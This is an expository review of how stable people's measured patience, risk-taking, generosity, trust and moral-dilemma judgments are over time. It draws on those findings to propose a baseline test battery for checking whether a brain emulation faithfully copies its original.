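Someone preparing for the scan may well be under stress. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 11 experiments with 1,097 participants. Experimenters caused stress by, for example, having people hold a hand in very cold water, or give a speech and do arithmetic in front of evaluators. On average, stress had no detectable effect on patience. The estimated shift was 0.18 SDs towards impatience, with a confidence interval from 0.57 SDs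 towards impatience to 0.20 SDs towards patience. Without one outlying study, the estimate shrank to 0.03 SDs.

That is mildly reassuring if someone has a stressful morning before a session. It is weak evidence about the effects of months of serious illness, because the participants were mostly healthy people in their late teens and twenties who did the task within two hours of the stressful event. An earlier meta-analysis by Fields and colleagues found a moderate-to-large link between stress and impatience. But it included questionnaires about stress over a lifetime, and as Forbes and colleagues note, low income can contribute to both stress and impatience.

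Hunger seems to make people less patient. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* compared the same people's choices in their normal state and after fasting, and found the effect for other rewards as well as food. The original's record should therefore include the time of the last meal. If the original was reliably less patient when hungry, but the emulation's patience never varies with its simulated meals, whatever was supposed to reproduce hunger may be faulty. Averaging the sessions would hide this difference between the original and the emulation.

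### Four ways to measure risk-taking

One of the four main ways researchers measure willingness to take risks is a lottery list. Each row might offer a choice between a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a sure sum, which rises from $10 in the first row to $90 in the last. Most people start by choosing the gamble and later switch to the sure sum. Someone who switches at $40 values the gamble at about $40, which is $10 less than its average payout, and so is somewhat averse to risk. Some people switch back and forth, and random answers can make a person seem more willing to take risks than they are.

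Balloon tasks are more like a game. Each pump of a simulated balloon earns a little money, but the balloon can burst at any time, and the player then loses the money earned on that balloon. The score is the average number of pumps.

The quickest method is to have people give a single rating of how willing they are to take risks, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Another method is to ask about actual habits, such as how many cigarettes they smoke a day or how often they drink.

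A person's rating of their own willingness to take risks can change considerably within months. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked at how 109 people rated their willingness to take financial risks on two occasions six months apart. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.54. A third of the people changed their rating by at least two points on the 11-point scale, and one in six by at least three. If an emulation answers 5 where the original person answered 7, the difference is therefore no real evidence of a fault.

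The largest comparison of these methods is by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. It covers 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. To compare measures that researchers had repeated after very different intervals, they fitted a model with three parts:

expected correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − change × (1 − stability of change^t))

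Reliability is the share of the variation between people that is not random error. Change is the fraction of that reliable variation that depends on things that can change over time, such as a person's circumstances. Stability of change is how much of this changeable part carries over from one year to the next.

Suppose reliability is 0.61, change is 0.5 and stability of change is 0.8. The expected correlation is 0.61 when the interval between measurements is close to zero, 0.55 after one year and 0.34 after ten. It never falls below 0.305, because half of the reliable part is permanent. For an emulation, the examiner mostly needs the reliability, which is the expected correlation at an interval of zero.

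Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for reported habits and 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lotteries and balloon games. The tasks were the least reliable even though most consisted of several trials, while most self-ratings were a single question. Among the habits, reliability ranged from 0.91 for smoking down to 0.18 for ethical risks. Among the tasks, it ranged only from 0.33 for investment tasks to 0.21 for insurance tasks.

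Self-reported smoking is the most stable of these measures, but it is nearly useless for testing an emulation. An emulation that has just started running hasn't smoked, so it can only report what it remembers of the original person's smoking. A correct answer shows that the memory survived, but not whether the emulation would want a cigarette. The same applies to questions about past drinking, gambling and fast driving.

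### Why different risk measures give different answers

A person who looks bold on one risk measure often looks cautious on another. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 young adults spend a day on 39 measures. The average correlation was 0.06 between self-ratings and behavioural tasks, and only 0.08 between different tasks. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages were almost what random ranking would have produced.

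Bagaïni and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger collection, with somewhat higher figures. Even if two noisy measures reflect the same trait, the highest correlation to expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The last column of the table gives this maximum for the average reliabilities above.

| Pair of measures | Average correlation | Highest correlation to expect |
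|---|---|---|
| Two self-ratings | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Two reported habits | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Self-rating and task | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Self-rating and habit | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Habit and task | 0.02 | 0.39 |

One interpretation is that people do have a general willingness to take risks, but tasks measure it poorly. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor that accounted for much of what self-ratings and habits had in common, but almost nothing in the tasks. Among the 109 people who returned after six months, the factor's retest correlation was 0.85. They also cite research on impulsiveness in which questionnaire scores correlated at about 0.5 with the opinions of people who knew the participant, compared with about 0.1 for task scores.

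Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that the tight structure of tasks may override people's ordinary tendencies, and that scores may partly reflect skill with numbers. The sums at stake may also be too small for people to care about. The reliability paradox may further weaken tasks as measures of a person's preferences.

The other reading is that people have no single risk preference to copy. They may work out what they want in response to the particular situation. Someone can be relaxed about catching a flight and very cautious with retirement savings. A small change in how a choice is presented can also change the answer. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which reviews this literature, points out that people are much more averse to risk when selling lotteries than when buying them. How people rank against one another also changes from one method to another, which matters more than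 if each method shifted everyone's score by the same amount.

The table partly supports both. Self-ratings and habits are each reliable enough to allow a correlation of 0.60, yet they correlate at only 0.06, so random error cannot explain the gap. Some of it comes from comparing different things, such as a rating for investment and a count of cigarettes, and some from differences in opportunity, since people without a car cannot drive recklessly. Two behavioural tasks, by contrast, correlate almost as highly as their poor reliability allows.

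Frey and colleagues' tasks do not fit that last result. They had a higher average retest correlation, 0.46, but still correlated with one another at only 0.08. This may be because most tasks in the larger collection concern money, such as gambles and investments, and so may measure the same thing, though unreliably. Frey and colleagues also used balloons, cards and a traffic test, which may measure different things.

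Bagaïni and colleagues report that reliability explained less than one per cent of the variation in correlations between measures, and conclude that noise is not the main reason for the poor agreement. But that figure concerns why some pairs of measures agree better than others. It does not show how high the correlations would be if all the measures were free of noise, so noise could still explain much of the poor agreement for tasks.

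An examiner can proceed without settling this, as long as they compare each measure only with its own baseline. If the original rated herself 8 out of 10 for risk-taking and the emulation keeps choosing the sure sum on a lottery list, its willingness to take risks may not have changed, because the original might have chosen the sure sum too.

### Which measures to include

The battery needs tasks that measure risk-taking, even though self-ratings are more reliable. Frey and colleagues suggest that self-ratings are steady because people answer them by recalling episodes from their own lives. An emulation with intact memories could answer the same way even if its motivations had been copied wrongly, so self-ratings alone could miss the error.

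No published battery combines these measures for this purpose. A reasonable selection for each session would be:

| Measure | Items per session | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary Choice Questionnaire, with no-wait questions | 27 + 3 | Identical questions for original and emulation |
| Choices with both payments in the future | about 7 | Separates general patience from the pull of money now |
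| Adaptive discounting task | 10 to 20 | A finer estimate of k |
| Choices between a gamble and a sure sum | about 30 | Harder to answer from memory than a self-rating |
| Stating what a gamble is worth | about 10 | A second method for the same taste |
| Self-ratings of risk-taking, in general and in six areas of life | 7 | Steady, and covers more than money |

The figures for patience rest on good evidence, but those for gambles are closer to guesses. Using 30 gambles is in line with current practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) used 20 adaptive discounting choices and 30 choices about risk. Adding many more gambles to a session would probably help little, since Frey and colleagues found that combining several lottery tasks into one factor did not substantially improve stability over six months.

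More sessions should improve reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a task with a reliability of 0.25 needs about six independent sessions to reach the 0.67 that a discounting measure typically achieves in one. If the original has time for only two or three sessions, the gambles will reveal only large changes.

Choices between gambles and sure sums deserve priority over balloon tasks. They were the only behavioural tasks in Frey and colleagues' study whose scores had something measurable in common. People who were better with numbers took slightly more risks in them, so the examiner should check the emulation's arithmetic before attributing differences from the original's choices to its motives. Questions about smoking, drinking and gambling are worth asking once before the scan, because the answers record the original's habits and can later be used to test the emulation's memory.

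It also helps to use two methods for the same gambles. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choosing between gambles with putting a price on them, and recommends collecting both so that analysts can look for inconsistencies and perhaps correct for the effect of each method. Ordinary people's choices often conflict with the prices they give. If the original person put high prices on gambles but usually chose the sure sum, a faithful emulation should do the same.

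The examiner should keep these scores separate. Suppose the original climbed mountains and kept her savings in the bank, but her emulation refuses a virtual climb and wants to put everything into a friend's start-up. Averaging the scores for physical and financial risk could give the same result for both of them and hide the change.

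## Measuring generosity, fairness and trust with economic games

Choices about gambles and delayed payments show what a person wants for herself. To find out how she treats other people, economists have her share money with a stranger.

### The rules, and what each choice mixes together

In the dictator game, the simplest of these games, one player receives $50 and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. The recipient can't reward or punish the giver, so a gift of $20 suggests generosity, though it may also come from a wish to look good in front of the experimenter.

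In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split the $50, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. A selfish proposer might offer $20 only because a lower offer could be refused. Having the same person play both this game and the dictator game helps to separate generosity from fear of rejection. If a woman offers $20 as a proposer but gives only $5 as a dictator, fear of rejection probably explains most of her offer. The responder's choice is better evidence of how much a person cares about fairness. Someone who refuses $10 gives up that money to deny the proposer $40, so she must object to the unequal split or be angry about it.

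The trust game has a sender and a responder. In the version in *Measuring Individual Risk Attitudes in the Lab* (Lönnqvist, Verkasalo and colleagues, 2014), each player started with 10 Talers, worth €6. The sender could send any whole number of Talers, the experimenter tripled it, and the responder decided how much to return. If the sender sends 6, the responder receives 18. If the responder then returns 9, the sender ends with 13 and the responder with 19. The sender profits only if the responder returns more than a third of the tripled sum.

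In *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, Chuang and Schechter (2015) point out that the amount sent in a trust game depends on altruism and risk aversion as well as trust. The amount returned depends on both altruism and reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness.

Public goods games measure cooperation in groups. In *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) gave each of four players 20 tokens to keep or put into a pool. Every token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but raised the group's total by 0.6.

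### Why people often give less the second time

The clearest evidence of drift comes from Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017), in *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*. They had German students play the same games three times, four weeks apart, and 35 students completed all three rounds. In four of the games, the student and the recipient each started with 500 lab cents (about €3.30), and the student could take any amount of the recipient's money. On average, the students took 302 cents in the first round, 425 in the second and 496 in the third. In the third round, no student took less than 450 on average.

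The students met new recipients each time, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what, so reputation doesn't explain the change. The same change occurred in a game where students chose whether to cooperate with another player. Depending on the version, 20 to 29 per cent cooperated at first but refused by the end, while 3 to 9 per cent did the reverse.

Brosig-Koch and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people who are new to a laboratory don't know what the experimenter expects, and they infer from a game about giving money away that they ought to give some. After a session or two, they learn that nobody reacts to what they do. The other is moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave more selfishly. The experiment could not show how much each contributed.

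Either way, drift of this size would badly distort a baseline. Suppose the original plays once before the scan and takes 302 cents. A perfect emulation that remembers the session might take 425, and the examiner could mistake the difference, a quarter of the money at stake, for a copying fault. More baseline sessions would reveal the trend, but they would also make the game less useful, because once the original takes everything, a faithful emulation and one that has lost all its generosity would play the same way. A memory fault could also make an emulation seem kinder, because one that had forgotten the earlier sessions might give as much as a first-time player.

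Cooperation in groups seems to drift less. Volk and colleagues tested 72 people, retested them after two and a half months, and retested 68 of them after five months. Average contributions were 9.1, 10.1 and 10.3 tokens, differences small enough to be due to chance. It isn't clear why these people stayed cooperative when the German students did not. Brosig-Koch and colleagues note that a public goods game involves strategy and a dictator game doesn't, but behavior in their own cooperation game drifted too.

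### How steady individuals are

Individuals can change a lot even when the average stays stable. Volk and colleagues sorted people into conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do; free riders, who contribute nothing; and everyone else. Between one session and the next, 66 per cent of people stayed in the same category. Half stayed in the same category for all three sessions, compared with about 22 per cent if people had switched at random. More than half of the original free riders had changed category by the second session, and most of those had become conditional cooperators. It would therefore not be unusual for an emulation to change category once.

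Lönnqvist and colleagues had 22 senders in the trust game play again after about a year. The amounts they sent in the two games had a correlation of 0.69. Half sent the same amount again, eight sent less and three sent more. The correlation is the highest in Chuang and Schechter's review of repeated games, but with so few people the true value could easily be 0.4 or 0.85.

In rural Paraguay, Chuang and Schechter found that people's answers to survey questions about trust were fairly stable over the years, but their choices in repeated dictator games were not. Villagers played four versions of the dictator game in 2007 and again in 2009, and the correlations between the two years ranged from −0.12 to 0.14, with 33 or 41 people in each comparison. Some villagers may not have understood the games. On a separate question about risk, 19 per cent in one year and 27 per cent in the other preferred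 a sure 50,000 guaraníes to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, although the gamble could not leave them worse off. For the German students' dictator games, the review calculates correlations of 0.09 to 0.48 from what appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment.

Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2012), in *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*, followed 196 households in a Vietnamese village for six years. The households could give money for a bridge in 2005 and 2009, and labour to connect it to the road in 2010. In 2011 they could put money into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and shared out. Correlations between pairs of these decisions ranged from 0.14 to 0.37, though Chuang and Schechter list 0.12 to 0.28 for the published version. The study can't show whether people became more or less generous, because the villagers used their own money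 in 2005 and money from outsiders in 2009 and 2011.

Those correlations look low for a paper whose title calls social preferences stable. Carlsson and colleagues defend the claim with a hypothetical population in which half the people never give to charity and the other half give 20 per cent of the times they are asked. Nobody's preferences change, yet gifts on any two occasions correlate at only 0.11, because even the altruists usually give nothing. The argument is sound, and it shows that an examiner can learn little from one gift. A perfect copy of one of these altruists would make a different choice from the original on 32 per cent of occasions.

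The ultimatum game is the least tested, and Chuang and Schechter's review lists no study that repeated it after weeks or months. The closest evidence is an experiment described by Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in which responders who could reconsider after filling in a questionnaire rejected fewer offers than those who could not. Rejection seems to depend partly on anger that fades within minutes, so the timing of the responder's decision needs to be the same before and after the scan.

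If scores from two sessions correlate at 0.3, comparing one session before the scan with one session of the emulation can flag only shifts of at least 2.3 population SDs. Few people's choices could shift that far in a game with a fixed sum to divide. Combining games should help. *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017), which covers more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, reports that people who cooperate in one game also tend to cooperate in others.

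### Six choices turned into an angle

In the social value orientation slider, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced in 2011, a person makes six choices about how to divide units of something valuable with a stranger. Each choice is from a range of combinations between two end points. The last two columns show what two kinds of people would choose, with their own payoff first.

| Item | Own payoff | Other person's payoff | As much as possible for oneself | Most equal split |
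|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 throughout | 85 to 15 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85 to 100 | 15 to 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50 to 85 | 100 to 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50 to 85 | 100 to 15 | 85, 15 | about 65, 65 |
| 5 | 100 to 50 | 50 to 100 | 100, 50 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | 100 to 85 | 50 to 85 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 |

Researchers average the six payoffs for each person and convert them into an angle:

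angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) ÷ (average for oneself − 50))

The formula subtracts 50 because the end points lie on a circle centred on 50 units for each person. The self-interested chooser in the table averages 92.5 for herself and 55.8 for the stranger, which gives about 8 degrees. Her choice on the first item doesn't affect her own payoff, so the table assumes that she gives the stranger the full 85. The equal splitter averages about 82.5 and 74.2, which gives about 37 degrees. Someone who cared equally about herself and the stranger would score 45 degrees.

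de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, gave the slider to 495 people from a representative Dutch panel, once a month from January to June 2021. Scores had an SD of 13 degrees and clustered near 8 and 35. The intraclass correlation was 0.78 among the 230 people who completed all six months. The average score stayed between 27 and 30 degrees throughout, so there was no sign of the slide into selfishness that Brosig-Koch and colleagues saw. The units were hypothetical, however, and generosity cost the participants nothing.

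With an SD of 13 and a correlation of 0.78, the standard error of measurement is 13 × √0.22, or 6.1 degrees. The reliable change formula gives a threshold of about 17 degrees for one session on each side. If the original scored 35, a typical prosocial score, and the emulation scored 8, the 27-degree drop would clearly count as a change. The test would miss a copying fault of that size about one time in eight, but it would miss a fault that lowered the score by 10 degrees about four times in five. Four sessions on each side would halve the threshold and detect the smaller fault nearly two times in three.

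How much the original's own scores vary also matters, because some people's scores are much more stable than others'. Among the Dutch participants, more than half of the month-to-month changes were smaller than one degree, but a minority of people moved a long way. If the original scored 35 in every baseline session, an emulation that scores 25 deserves investigation even though the difference is within the group threshold. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues discarded about 14 per cent of responses as inconsistent, and the intraclass correlation rose to 0.90 under stricter rules.

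People also became more consistent with practice. The correlation between one month's scores and the next rose from 0.75 in the first two months to 0.84 in the last two. Someone with time for several sessions before the scan could treat the first as a rehearsal.

A baseline should record the angle itself, not just a label, though many researchers reduce it to one, with "prosocial" starting at 22.45 degrees. About 12 per cent of the Dutch participants changed category from one month to the next, and those near a boundary were more likely to switch. An emulation whose angle fell from 23 degrees to 22 would get a new label for a trivial difference, while one whose angle fell from 50 to 25 would keep its old label.

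Single items are worth checking too. On item 2, both people receive the most at the same end of the range, and nearly all the Dutch participants chose that end. An emulation that took 85 and left the stranger 15 would be giving up some of its own payoff to hurt someone, or would have misread the question.

### When beliefs change and preferences do not

A person can play differently because her expectations of her partner have changed. Suppose a man sends 8 of his 10 Talers because he thinks the responder will return half of the tripled sum, which would leave him with 14. His emulation may be exactly as generous and as willing to take risks as he is, but send only 2 because it suspects that people feel free to cheat a computer program.

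Beliefs matter a good deal in practice. Lönnqvist and colleagues asked senders what share of their money they expected back. Each additional ten percentage points was associated with sending about 0.8 Talers more, after controlling for age, gender and attitude to risk. Some of this association may arise because generous people assume that others are generous.

Experience in the games can change beliefs for years. In Paraguay, people whose partners had returned a larger share in the 2002 trust game tended to give more in the 2007 dictator game, with a correlation of 0.21. One man who had sent everything in 2002 and got nothing back told one of the researchers five years later that he had learned his lesson.

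The strategy method removes part of this problem by having the player state in advance what she would do in every possible case. An ultimatum responder says whether she would accept offers such as $0, $5 or $10, and a trust game responder says how much she would return for each amount she might receive. Volk and colleagues had players fill in a table with 21 rows, one for each average contribution the other three players might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. A player who would match the others' average writes 5 beside 5 and 15 beside 15, regardless of how generous she expects them to be. If the original and the emulation fill in the table alike but contribute different amounts when they have to guess what the others will give, the difference probably lies in their beliefs about the others rather than in their willingness to cooperate.

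The strategy method has two weaknesses. It can't help with choices that a player makes before the partner moves, such as an ultimatum offer or the amount sent in a trust game. For these choices, the examiner should ask the original and the emulation what they expect the partner to do, and record the answer with the choice. The method also makes people react less emotionally. Brosig-Koch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which players punished unfair partners much less often when they decided in advance than when they reacted to an actual unfair move. An emulation whose anger had been damaged could therefore fill in the table correctly and still fail to react when somebody cheated it. The examiner would need to include a few rounds with live reactions to catch that.

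Another safeguard is to use the same partners for the original and the emulation. Before the baseline begins, volunteers could play the games while the examiner records their choices. The original and later the emulation would then face these volunteers and read the same description of each, such as "this person returned half of the money in eight out of ten games." If the emulation trusts a partner less than the original did, a different guess about how strangers behave is a less likely explanation. The emulation might still doubt the description, or expect people to treat an emulation worse, so the examiner still needs to ask what it expects.

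None of the repeat studies described here used recorded partners, so nobody knows how much recorded partners would help. The volunteers and their payments should at least be real. Chuang and Schechter cite an experiment in which people behaved less consistently in later experiments after researchers had deceived them. The examiner should also announce only the total winnings, not the result of each round, as Volk and colleagues did, so that one greedy partner doesn't change how the original plays in every later session.

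## Measuring judgments about moral dilemmas

Most economic games put only money at stake. Psychologists use sacrificial dilemmas to find out how a person weighs one life against several. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it to a track where it would kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

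Researchers call a verdict in favour of pulling the lever or pushing the man "utilitarian", because it saves the most lives, and a verdict against it "deontological", because it follows a rule against killing. They usually treat a person's share of utilitarian verdicts as a measure of how much that person cares about consequences compared with rules. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a review of this research, describes a study in 45 countries. In every country, people were more willing to pull the lever than to push the man. An original who would pull the lever but refuse to push the man is therefore quite normal, and a baseline should record each verdict separately.

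### How often people change their answers

*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer et al., 2017) tested 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. People said whether the harmful action in each of five dilemmas was appropriate. Their average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. People rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names for the second session so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories and repeat their earlier answers.

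| Dilemma | Test-retest correlation | Rating changed | Crossed the midpoint | Moved off the midpoint | Moved onto the midpoint | Average size of a crossing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark: make a noise that draws a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 5% | 6% | 3.4 |
| Gas: flip a switch that sends poison gas to one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 7% | 8% | 3.4 |
| Footbridge: push a man in front of a railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 3.4 |
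| Transplant: kill a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Expedition: cut a fellow hostage's throat | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 7% | 6% | 3.2 |
| Baby: smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 9% | 5% | 3.4 |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 3.6 |

About half of the ratings changed, typically by two points, and one in seven crossed the midpoint, which reversed the verdict. Ratings of the gas leak case, which has the same structure as the switch dilemma, were the least stable. Verdicts on the transplant case reversed least often, but the correlation for its ratings was one of the lowest, probably because nearly everyone opposed killing the patient.

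The overall figure was 0.66 in both studies, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count theirs as a replication. But their figure is the average of six correlations for single dilemmas, while the earlier one is for an average of five answers, which should be steadier than any single answer. Their seven-point scale may partly explain why single answers did as well as the earlier average, since a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how firm a view is. A baseline should probably use the scale.

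### Whether people had changed their minds for reasons

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session a week later, and 241 people gave usable answers. The researchers wanted to know whether people had changed their verdicts for reasons, perhaps after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it with a friend. If so, an examiner should compare the emulation with the original person's latest verdicts. An average of all the sessions would be a better guide if the changes were random.

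Changes of verdict that come from reasoning should last, but most of the changes here did not. People who reversed a verdict between the first and second sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who changed. Only 16 per cent of people reported that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for about 19 per cent of the reversals.

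*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a thesis on the same three sessions, reports that for each point a rating moved in one interval, it tended to move 0.39 points the opposite way in the other. This figure would be 0.5 if every change were independent noise and zero if every change were permanent. By this rough estimate, nearly four-fifths of the variation in the changes was temporary, so it is better to average the sessions. The overall correlation also rose to 0.74 between the last two sessions, which is another reason to treat the first as a rehearsal.

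Philosophers designed the dilemmas to be hard, so Rehren also tested whether judgments about them are unusually unsteady, comparing them with ratings of general moral statements from two questionnaires, one on moral foundations. The questionnaires' correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.87, and those for the dilemmas fell in the middle. Reversal rates were also similar, at 12 to 14 per cent for the dilemmas and 10 to 20 per cent for the moral foundations statements. Rehren concludes that dilemmas are not atypical. However, in the reversal comparison, people rated the dilemmas only a week apart but the statements one to two and a half years apart. Over equal intervals, judgments about the dilemmas would probably be less steady than ratings of the statements.

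### Close calls change most

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 52 people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. People answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients came up twice in each session. In one easy pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain five years and had none. People chose the patient they usually chose at least 99 per cent of the time on the easy pairs, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

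Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to factors such as years of life, dependents and time on the waiting list. Adding up the weights gave each patient a score, and people changed their answers most often when the two patients' scores were close. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the changes.

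*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with the same design, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and again did so more often on hard pairs. Some people relied more and more on the factor they cared about most. If the original was simplifying her choices in this way before the scan, a faithful emulation might keep simplifying them.

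These percentages are lower than the matching reversal rates. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14 per cent of the time will give different answers in two sessions about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

### From one reversal to a pattern

Suppose a woman judges 20 dilemmas before her scan, and each verdict has a 15 per cent chance of reversing between one session and the next. A perfect emulation would then reverse three verdicts on average, and would have a 96 per cent chance of reversing at least one. A single mismatch, such as the emulation refusing to pull a lever that she would have pulled, is therefore very weak evidence about the copy's accuracy.

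Without a fault, seven or more reversals would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold for suspecting one. A fault that raised the reversal rate to 40 per cent would produce at least seven reversals three times in four.

The direction of the reversals also matters. Six reversals in mixed directions would not be remarkable, but a perfect emulation would reject six or more of the 12 actions she had approved, and approve none she had rejected, only about once in 800 attempts. If the emulation did this, a greater reluctance to sacrifice people would be a likelier explanation than chance.

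The example assumes that verdicts on all dilemmas are equally likely to change and that reversals are independent. But a bad mood could change several verdicts at once, which would call for a higher alarm threshold. Several baseline sessions would show which verdicts the original person never changed, and reversing one of those should count for more than reversing one on which she wavered.

The Spearman–Brown formula roughly estimates how many dilemmas a stable average needs. Given a reliability of 0.66 for five yes-or-no answers, it predicts 0.80 for ten and 0.89 for 20. If the real gain is only half as large, as the survey of 889 datasets suggests, 20 dilemmas would reach about 0.77. One session on each side could then detect a shift as small as 1.3 population SDs, compared with 1.6 for five dilemmas. Helzer and colleagues also had larger groups make 32 judgments, and report near-perfect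 consistency once they combined the answers. About 20 to 30 dilemmas per session therefore seems sensible.

### Separating outcomes, rules and reluctance to act

A person's average score on moral dilemmas can stay the same while the motives behind the answers change. Gawronski and Ng point out that people with strong psychopathic traits give more utilitarian verdicts in trolley problems, probably because they mind causing harm less, not because they care more about saving lives. An emulation that had lost its aversion to killing could therefore look like one that had become more concerned about saving lives.

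The process dissociation model separates these possibilities by adding dilemmas in which the harm does not increase overall wellbeing. Someone who cares about outcomes should accept useful harm and reject pointless harm, while someone who follows a rule against harm should reject both. The model gives two scores:

concern for outcomes = share of pointless harms rejected − share of useful harms rejected

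rejection of harm as such = share of useful harms rejected ÷ (1 − concern for outcomes)

Suppose the original person rejects 90 per cent of pointless harms and 40 per cent of useful ones. She scores 0.5 for sensitivity to outcomes and 0.8 for sensitivity to the rule. Her emulation also rejects 40 per cent of useful harms, so ordinary dilemmas would show no difference between them. But it rejects only 50 per cent of pointless harms, which lowers its scores to 0.1 for outcomes and 0.44 for the rule.

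Another problem is that rejecting harm in these stories always means doing nothing, so a person might refuse to push the man because she thinks killing is wrong or because she dislikes intervening in anything. The CNI model (consequences, norms and inaction) adds stories in which a moral rule requires action. Each story has four versions, and in one story a hospital director must decide what to do about a student with a contagious virus. The table's last column gives invented figures for how often one person would act across many such stories.

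| Version | Choice that gives the best outcome | Choice that follows the rule | How often she acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the student a drug that stops the virus spreading but will kill her; the virus is deadly to children and old people | Act | Don't act | 44% |
| Give her the same drug; the virus causes only stomach cramps | Don't act | Don't act | 14% |
| Break quarantine to save her life; the virus causes only stomach cramps | Act | Act | 79% |
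| Break quarantine to save her life; the virus is deadly to children and old people | Don't act | Act | 49% |

The model assumes that a person chooses the best outcome with probability C. If she doesn't, she follows the rule with probability N, and if she does neither, she declines to act with probability I. The invented figures fit these equations exactly:

- C = 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30
- N = (0.49 − 0.14) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.50
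- I = 1 − 0.14 ÷ (0.70 × 0.50) = 0.60

Real answers never fit so neatly, so researchers use software to find the three values that match them best.

Luke and Gawronski tested American online workers twice, a month apart. Gawronski and Ng report retest correlations of 0.81 for concern for consequences, 0.84 for concern for norms and 0.41 for general reluctance to act. If the person and the emulation each took the test once, the smallest detectable shifts would be about 1.2, 1.1 and 2.1 population standard deviations, respectively. The first two scores are among the most stable candidates for a value battery, but a change in reluctance to act would be detectable only if it were very large.

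The first two scores also had higher test-retest reliability over a month than internal consistency across the dilemmas within a session, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.78. Some people may have remembered their answers, but people may also react to particular stories in lasting ways of their own, which is a reason to give the emulation the same stories.

The standard set has 24 dilemmas and a larger one has 48. Gawronski and Ng recommend dropping the four versions of a story about an abduction because they did not measure concern for norms properly. The software also can't estimate all three scores for someone who always chooses the best outcome or always follows the rule, which is a more serious problem when testing one person. A newer method, the CAN algorithm, avoids this by calculating each score separately. Critics also say that participants often disagree with researchers about which option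 has the greater benefits. This matters less when the examiner only compares an emulation with its own original, because both presumably read the stories in the same way.

The wording and instructions must be the same for the person and her emulation, because changing them can change the answers. People show more concern for moral norms when asked whether an action is acceptable than when asked whether they would do it, and *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that reflecting on reasons has a similar effect. Gawronski and Ng also link stress to greater reluctance to act, so an anxious person might seem more passive before the scan than her emulation does later.

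### The objection that dilemmas are artificial

Critics doubt that answers to dilemmas people rarely face, such as whether to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop a trolley, predict real moral decisions. Gawronski and Ng describe the evidence as mixed. In one of the better studies, people could earn money for themselves or for charity by lying about how many coin tosses they had predicted correctly. Those who showed more concern for norms in the CNI dilemmas lied less in both cases. But those who showed more concern for consequences were no more likely to lie for charity, where that concern should have mattered.

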